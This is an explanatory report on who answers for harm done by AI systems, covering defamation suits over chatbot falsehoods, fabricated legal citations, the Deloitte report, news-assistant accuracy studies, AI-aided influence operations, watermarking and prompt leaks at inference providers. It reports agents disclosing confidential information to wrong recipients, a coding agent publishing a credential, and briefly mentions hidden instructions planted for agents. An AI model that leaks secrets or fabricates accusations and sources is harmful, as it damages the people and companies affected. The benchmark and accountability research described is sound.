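The first major ruling on a chatbot's false statement, *Walters v. OpenAI*, went against the claimant. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial in May 2025.

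The court gave three reasons for ruling against Walters, each sufficient by itself. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produces made-up information and had seen repeated warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would make mistakes. The court, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, answered that such a rule would make developers liable for every error however careful they were, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and he didn't contest the testimony of OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. OpenAI's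 knowledge that the system would make errors therefore didn't prove negligence, at least when the company had unchallenged evidence of its efforts to reduce them. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it, while smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard.

Goldman also writes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. But the facts in Walters were unusually favourable to that defence, because the only reader had seen the warnings, doubted the answer and found out the truth. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that warnings will carry the same weight as people come to trust AI more. She expects Walters would also have struggled in England, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious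 harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader doesn't believe the statement. Because chatbots give different users different answers, claimants may also find it hard to prove how many people saw a falsehood.

Two later suits against Google have survived attempts to end them early. In one, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights Starbuck's theory of actual malice, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot.

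Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the parties exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She thought it was too early to rule out that an AI tool could review its own programming. The chatbot's account is weak proof of what Google intended because, like the PocketOS agent's confession, it is only generated text. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta but dropped it.

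James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says he complained within days and Google privately apologised for an unknown error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint of 14 October lists further false statements up to late September 2026, including another about a life sentence. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. If his account is right, his complaints to Google will help him do that, because Google could no longer say it didn't know the statements were false.

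Google's defence in that case resembles its argument in Munich. In January it told the court that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that overviews state facts, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September. He found that whether a disclaimer had appeared was a disputed fact he couldn't resolve at that stage.

Google's position is awkward because it tells the public that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate, which invites people to rely on them, but tells the court that reasonable people wouldn't take them as fact. A company can say without contradicting itself that its product is usually right and sometimes wrong, but knowing only that gives a reader no reason to doubt a particular sentence about Keene.

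### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for filing invented citations. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they cited invented cases and stood by them after the court questioned the citations.

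Penalties have since become harsher in some courts. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought fines were not deterring the practice, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were made up. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because those lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite false authorities risk contempt proceedings, and referred those involved to their regulators.

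Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has tracked court decisions worldwide that involve AI hallucinations in legal filings. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts, given how few cases he has found.

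The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable. At the same pace, a full quarter would have about 200 cases, little more than half the previous quarter's total. Filings drafted with older models would still have been reaching judges in those weeks, so much of that drop probably reflects decisions that Charlotin hadn't yet found or recorded. The third-quarter count may still rise for the same reason. Recording delays are less likely to explain the fall from the first quarter to the second, but that fall is only 6%.

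Better models could still explain a real decline, especially if more people now use AI to write filings, since errors per filing would then have fallen faster than the count. But the database contains only cases in which someone noticed the error and a judge wrote about it. Robert links to a report in *Texas Lawyer* suggesting that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. If a brief cites a real case for a point the judges never decided, searching for the case's name won't reveal the mistake, and the opponent has to read the judgment. Fewer recorded cases could therefore mean fewer errors or errors that are harder to see. Someone would have to check a random sample of filings from each quarter to find out which.

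The British barrister Matthew Lee is less reassured than Charlotin. In February 2025 he knew of two or three UK cases and expected better technology to solve the problem. By late October 2026 his collection had 100 entries (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The thirteen latest additions include *LMT Property Investors v Revenue Scotland*, a tax dispute, and *S and T (Children: Domestic Abuse)*, a family case. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

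In Lee's provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Professional discipline therefore doesn't apply to most of those involved, who have no licence to lose and often no legal training. A judge can still order them to pay costs or disregard their arguments. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots.

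### Whose statement, and whose job to check it?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose treating an AI system as speaking for the person or organisation that deploys it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares the system to an employee. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and if using software removed that liability, companies would have another reason to replace those people. The essay also distinguishes carriers such as telephone companies, which transmit other people's words, from publishers, which choose their own. US law shields internet services from liability for information that someone else provides. Schneier classes AI Overviews with publishers because the system rewrites what it finds.

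The essay estimates that Google produces 16,000 false AI overviews every second, by applying an error rate of about 10% to five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true number is lower. Most of these errors harm nobody, but some do serious damage. In an Ontario lawsuit, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges such damage from an overview that identified him as a sex offender.

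Grünecker argues for continuing to treat AI search as an intermediary, because the system writes each answer in response to a user's prompt, using other people's material. If every answer counted as the provider's own statement, providers might suppress accurate but unflattering information to protect themselves. In the Munich case, a cruder system might have refused to answer any question about scams, including questions about the companies that really ran them.

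That risk is real, but its size is unknown. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence. The user's prompt is also a poor excuse for the false statement in that case. Autocomplete helped the user ask about a scam, but the user didn't supply the false connection to other companies.

Schneier's rule becomes harder to apply when several companies are involved. Google both built the model behind its overviews and published them. If a restaurant review site instead publishes summaries written by another firm's model, and one reports a case of food poisoning that never happened, Schneier's rule makes the site responsible, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. The Munich court's point about control over the algorithms would place at least part of the responsibility on the model's developer. The restaurant is better off claiming against the site,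 which chose to publish the summary and can remove it at once. The site can then seek to recover its losses from the developer if their contract allows.

Expecting users to verify a statement is reasonable when they have both the duty and the means, as lawyers do. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, and a customer who opened the linked page would have found two contradictory statements on the same company's website, with nothing to show which was right. In defamation cases, the reader can check the statement, but someone else suffers if nobody does. Keene, for example, can't make strangers look up his criminal record. When a reader does check, as Riehl did, there may be little harm to compensate, which explains much of the difference between *Walters* and the Munich judgment. Warnings should count as evidence of what a particular reader believed, but they are much less convincing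 as a general release from liability to people who never saw them or agreed to anything.

A possible compromise would require providers to act once someone complains, which would spare them from checking billions of answers in advance. The Munich court was willing to consider this if the duty covered more than obvious violations. The main difficulty, as the publisher's and Keene's experiences show, is that a model can generate the same falsehood again in different words, whereas a deleted web page stays deleted. Google told the court that the disputed texts no longer appeared, but the court still granted the injunction because nothing reliably ruled out their return.

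## How do generated falsehoods become misinformation, and who can be held to account for it?

Once a model's false statement appears in a report or on a website, people can repeat it without using the model. Researchers usually call a falsehood misinformation when those who spread it believe it, and disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. The difference affects who can be held to account. People who pass on an error by accident usually do so under their own name, so a forum can ask what they checked, while those who set out to deceive have normally hidden their identity.

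### How an invented fact acquires a source

Suppose a model invents a book and a consultant leaves it in a footnote. A student who trusts the consultant cites the book too. An AI search tool then finds the student's essay and presents the book as real, with a link to the essay. Each step gives the falsehood a more respectable source. The tool's answer may report the essay accurately, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

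Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, demonstrated the last step by publishing a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a championship that didn't exist. A day later Google's AI repeated the ranking, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article republished by the Miami Herald. Google replied that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That is a fair response to this example, but an invented reference is hardest to contradict when the topic is obscure and only one or two pages cover it.

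Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online and got misinformation both before and after it published articles on those claims.

### The Deloitte report

The first steps are well documented in an Australian case. In December 2024 the country's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

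The department had agreed that Deloitte could analyse the software's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. But Deloitte explained in a letter, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), that its staff had also used AI for two finishing tasks. They asked ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete the draft citations from a source list and a style guide. It is unsurprising that the tools invented some of the missing details, because a request to complete a citation leaves little room for "I don't know".

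On 22 August a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's concerns about Deloitte's report. The correspondence, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had never written them. The report cited one of them on five pages. A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney existed under another title, but the academic objected that it didn't make the point Deloitte cited it for. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

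Deloitte told the finance department on 2 September that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. It added that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this six days later, writing that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never told her department that AI was responsible. She asked the firm to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

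Deloitte refunded the instalment, which was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract. The Greens (2025), an opposition party, complained about this after a Senate hearing. In an apology letter on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This account was franker than the one it had given in September.

Deloitte has maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The corrected version of 26 September changed the citations, rewrote the court summary and disclosed the code analysis tool that the department had approved. In its covering letter, Deloitte did not mention any such disclosure for the tools that had produced the errors. The department had to replace the report again on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

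No one blames the model's developer in the released letters. Deloitte had sold the report as its own expert work, so it had to answer for the footnotes, much as lawyers answer for the cases they cite in court filings. The department could easily get some money back because the contract tied a payment to quality. Crawford had no contract with Deloitte and could only ask for a correction. The discovery depended on luck, since it took a reader who knew the field well enough to notice that a colleague's book didn't exist.

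### AI assistants and the news

Most people who get a false answer from an AI assistant have no consultant to hold to account. The largest study of such answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, drawn from real searches, to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

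They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure is broader than a factual error rate because it includes answers with poor sources, missing context or opinions presented as fact. Significant problems with facts or quotations affected 20% of the answers. Separating the categories changes the ranking of the assistants. The factual column below is derived from the study's published counts and leaves out misquotation.

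| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant factual inaccuracy | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest serious factual errors. Its main failing was citing sources that didn't support its claims, or citing none, so readers couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of to the programme.

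Such an answer harms Radio France, which didn't write it. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Audiences blame both the AI company and the news brand.

The study has limits. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do, and the broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for readers. The models are also old, and the share of BBC-rated answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since the previous round. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in a Reuters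 Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

Newer tests by other organisations have had more mixed results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

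Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions, but several presented outdated rules as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Nobody planted these mistakes, but someone claiming a benefit could lose money because of them.

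### Who opens the links?

Google prints a warning under its AI Overviews to double-check the answers. That shifts some of the responsibility to readers, so it matters whether the links let them check. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how Oumi, a start-up, tested the overviews for the *New York Times*. Its software ran searches from SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions, and collected the overviews and the passages they cited. One AI model judged whether each answer was correct, and another judged whether the cited passages supported every claim in it.

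Of 1,609 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, and 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The 56% that newspapers reported appears to come from a smaller comparison of 158 searches, where it was a share of all overviews, not just the correct ones. The error makes little difference, because 57% of the correct overviews in the full sample contained an unsupported claim. However, the reported decline in supported answers from Google's Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 rests on those 158 searches.

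Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb answers that Gemini scores within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version, which addresses the first objection but not the second. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages Google had highlighted, so it may have missed support further down the page. One unsupported detail was also enough to fail an otherwise sound answer. The 39% therefore probably understates how often a reader who checked the whole page could confirm the main point.

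Few readers seem to check the sources behind AI answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with one. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The products differ, but even the higher, self-reported figure implies that three in four users don't check. A company that relies on readers to catch errors can measure whether they check, and the available measurements suggest that they rarely do.

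### Fake journalists and a false research centre

Deliberate campaigns exploit the same trust in sources. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. Antoniuk (2026) summarises OpenAI's findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local researchers, who wrote much of its output themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. ChatGPT produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But the accounts mostly used ChatGPT for office work, writing reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using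 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran, using ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. They achieved more by persuading editors, an old method, than through the cheap mass production that people often fear from AI. OpenAI remarked that both operations closely resembled those from before AI.

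CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6, its first high-impact ratings. According to CFR, an American think tank, OpenAI had placed an earlier campaign at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe an operation's reach. Wide reach doesn't show that a campaign persuaded anyone, and DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) notes that it remains uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion. Some of the evidence also comes from the operators' reports to their bosses, in which they presumably had a reason to overstate their success, though OpenAI investigated the claims.

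The operators are the obvious people to hold responsible, but no forum can easily reach them. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and OpenAI named no individuals. OpenAI could close their accounts, but this sanction is real but mild because operators may use several AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI had reported in February. The editors are easier to reach. They accepted work from contributors who didn't exist, some of whom a video call might have exposed. However, OpenAI didn't name the outlets, so their readers have no way to ask what the editors checked.

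### What labels and provenance marks can establish

A common proposal is to mark AI-generated material so that people can recognise it. A publisher can add a visible label. Software can attach a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. This record reveals tampering, but it is lost if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the content itself.

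One common text watermark uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the software favours one half. About 50% of the tokens in unmarked text come from the favoured half. If 140 tokens in a 200-token passage come from it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 25-token citation is too short to judge as confidently, because about 2% of unmarked citations of that length would contain 18 or more favoured tokens. A detector with that cutoff would wrongly flag about six of 300 human-written footnotes of that length. Rewording a passage also makes the watermark harder to detect.

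Even a perfect mark would show only where something came from. In Deloitte's reference list, it would have flagged the correct citations that AI had formatted along with the invented ones. It would have flagged the Iranian articles, but also articles by honest journalists who use ChatGPT to improve their prose. The Russian centre's research would have carried no mark because people wrote it, and the deception was about who was paying for it. A missing mark proves little, since some models don't add one. Marks are more useful for deciding what to check. If Deloitte had disclosed how it prepared its citations, the department could have asked for a check before publication.

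Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, although a July 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market extra time. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Since 2 August 2026, they must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) stresses that this rule doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI.

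Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, publishers don't need to disclose AI-generated text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This is a sensible exchange for accountability, because a reader with a complaint gains more from a named publisher than from a label. The weak point is the review, because Article 50 doesn't require the text to be true and reviewers can miss errors, as Deloitte's staff did when they reviewed their citations.

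## How does confidential company information escape through AI systems, and who bears the loss?

A company can lose money when an AI system reveals confidential information to the wrong people, even if everything the system says is true. A recipe, a customer list or an unreleased chip design is valuable largely because competitors don't have it. The law protects such information as a trade secret only while it isn't generally known and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can't make a competitor forget the information, so a leak is harder to correct than an airline chatbot's mistake about fares.

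Confidential information can escape when an employee types it into an outside service, when a company that handles the prompt exposes it, or when an AI agent authorized to read it sends it to someone who isn't. These routes often combine. For example, an employee may send a prompt they should not have, which later leaks from a supplier the employer has never heard of.

### What happens after an employee presses Enter

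Samsung's chip division began letting its staff use ChatGPT in March 2023, and Korean newspapers reported three leaks within about three weeks. All three came from employees using the tool for their work, not from a break-in. Two had pasted in source code they wanted help with, and another had submitted the contents of an internal meeting to get minutes. Samsung limited the length of prompts, and in May it banned generative AI tools from company devices.

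Text leaves the company's control as soon as an employee sends it to a chatbot. Encryption protects it on the way, but an ordinary chatbot provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider commonly stores the conversation so the user can return to it, and its staff may read samples when investigating abuse. Some terms also allow the provider to train later models on the text, and those models might then reproduce it.

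Thieves can steal any stored copy, and courts can demand it. Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove the stored copy. In May 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, which it had to do until September. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations.

Security companies publish many estimates of how often employees paste confidential information into AI tools, and most deserve caution. Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, reported in 2023 that 11% of what employees pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. The data was classified by Cyberhaven's own software and came from customers worried enough about leaks to have bought it. The figure is decent evidence that the practice was common in 2023, but a poor estimate for any particular company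 today.

### The companies behind one prompt

An employee who uses an approved tool may still be sending text to several companies. If the software firm behind the furniture shop's support agent doesn't run its own model, it may send each prompt to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one connection. The aggregator passes the prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers, and that provider may forward it again. The shop may know the name of only one of these companies. Every company in the chain can see the full prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

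Many providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them. This reduces what a thief can find later, but the provider's computer still has to hold a readable copy of the text while the model processes it, and an intruder can take it then. The promise also binds only the company that made it. A customer who switches the setting on at the aggregator has to trust that every company that handles the data afterwards honours it too.

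### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The industrial security company Dragos tested these promises between July and November 2026. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (19 November 2026). His team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and put unique secrets in each, including web links, passwords and keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that recorded every visit.

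Each secret existed in one prompt and nowhere else, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could link each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. The team also traced prompts through about 2,000 routes, partly by including a link to an image and recording which computers fetched it. Several hundred routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

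Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker stole every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent in a single request. The provider had rejected some of the requests before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

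In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

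Other people read prompts without breaking in, by selling access to AI models. On one online marketplace, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered cheap access, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. The same person also tried a key that Dragos had sent through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

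Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. The systems opened links even when the prompts went to American companies that host the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

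Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, and inferred that whoever posted the complete link in the chat was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The message is strong evidence that someone had kept the link, but weaker evidence that they had kept the rest of the prompt, because a log containing only complete links would explain it equally well. A stored link alone could still matter a great deal to a customer, since anyone who has a private link to a document can often open it.

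### How the companies responded

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found to be breached.

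Together AI is one of several providers that have since described incidents of their own. It had collected samples of customers' prompts during software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened this repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). An intruder downloaded the samples, including five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. The leak was possible because Together AI kept the samples and let an agent that could reach the credential publish code.

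Phala, another provider, reported that an attacker had taken over a server running without its full protections and could read requests to one model between 21 October and 8 November. Novita blamed a routing fault that sent some requests on to MiniMax, the Chinese company that built the model, and acknowledged that third parties might have read or stored them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises all three notices and reports that Together AI has made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

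MiniMax said in its own notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and opened some, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. The company has disabled this on the paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that other content had reached third parties. Dragos didn't name the Chinese lab in its research, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it was MiniMax. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

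### What the experiment can't show about the largest providers

The experiment provides strong evidence of leaks at particular companies but doesn't measure how common leaks are. Calculating a rate from the three breaches would require the number of providers tested and the number of prompts each received. Applying such a rate to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would be especially misleading, because their own services may work very differently from those of a small company renting out open models.

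If no alarm goes off at a large provider, that is also weak evidence that the provider is safe. Suppose a thief copies one request in every 100,000 at a provider that received 10,000 planted prompts. The thief has about a 10% chance of copying any of the planted prompts, and Dragos would notice only if the thief then used the secret. A spy who searched the prompts for takeover plans and ignored the keys would never set off the alarm.

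For large companies, an opened link is also ambiguous evidence of a leak. One large American provider kept opening a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services have an ordinary reason to open links, so the visits show that the company kept the link, but not that an employee read the prompt or an intruder stole it.

Dragos sells security products and benefits from the attention, but its central findings are easier to check than Cyberhaven's 11% figure because a provider can compare the planted keys and request times with its own records. Two companies, Together AI and Phala, have also confirmed incidents in which outsiders obtained or could read customers' prompts.

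### Agents that send information to the wrong person

An agent can disclose a secret even if every supplier keeps its promises. The furniture shop's agent, for example, needed only its ordinary permissions to send Peter Hall's address to Irene Hall. Outsiders can also try to cause such disclosures by hiding instructions in material an agent reads.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake when no attacker is involved. The test builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a disclosure is proper or improper depending on who receives the information and in what context. For example, a sales manager may need to know the lowest price the company would accept in a negotiation, but the customer must not find out.

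The test has 125 office tasks, such as preparing a message for a superior, a colleague or an outside partner. In the standard version, the agent can find four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive piece. The conveyance rate is the share of needed pieces that it passed on.

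| Model | First released | Violation rate | Violation rate with outside recipients | Conveyance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | September 2024 | 42.6% | 45.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21.3% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 50.9% | 45.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 25.9% | 8.3% | 94.6% |
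| o3 | April 2025 | 32.2% | 18.9% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | July 2025 | 31.1% | 19.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27.8% | 16.7% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Fu and colleagues found that models that conveyed more useful information also tended to leak more, which they describe as a persistent trade-off between usefulness and privacy, but the correlation is only about 0.4. Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 passed on nearly the same share of the needed information, but Grok-3 committed about twice as many violations. A deployer can therefore reduce leaks considerably by choosing a different model that is just as useful.

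The column for outside recipients matters most for trade secrets. Most models did better there than they did on average, though GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 did worse. These figures are imprecise because each comes from about 25 tasks, so GPT-4.1's 8.3% represents about two mistakes.

GPT-5 disclosed 11% of the sensitive pieces of information. If these leaks had been spread randomly, about 38% of tasks would have contained at least one, but only 28% did. The leaks must therefore cluster in certain tasks, so a company could learn more from testing its agent on its own workflows than from an average leak rate.

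The whole test is a simulation in which GPT-5.2 generated the documents and judged whether the agent had disclosed them. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in 83% to 91% of cases, so small differences between models mean little. The newest model in the table was 16 months old by December 2026, and current models may do better. But Fu and colleagues doubt that larger models or longer reasoning would solve the problem, since neither reliably reduced leaks in their experiments.

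CI-Work examines only the agent's final message. *AgentLeak* (2026), which tested several agents working together, also examined the messages they sent each other. It used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sensitive information leaked through internal messages about 69% of the time and through the final output about 27%. An internal message does no harm if it never leaves the company, but the risk grows if another firm runs one of the agents or if many employees can read the logs.

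*PrivacyPeek*, another benchmark, measures what agents collect. An agent that opens 40 personnel files to find one telephone number may reply with only the number, and CI-Work would record no violation. But if the agent uses an outside model, the contents of all 40 files may have gone to the provider and any company behind it. Dragos's findings make this exposure a practical concern.

Coding agents can also disclose information by publishing it, as some did with screenshots in September 2026. A screenshot can include whatever else was on the screen, and a filter that searches text for passwords will miss one in an image unless it also extracts text from images.

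### When a disclosure costs legal protection

A leak gives someone else the information, and the owner may also lose the right to stop them using it. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. US and EU law both require owners to take measures that are reasonable in the circumstances to keep their information secret, so a secret can remain protected even if a thief defeats a sensible precaution.

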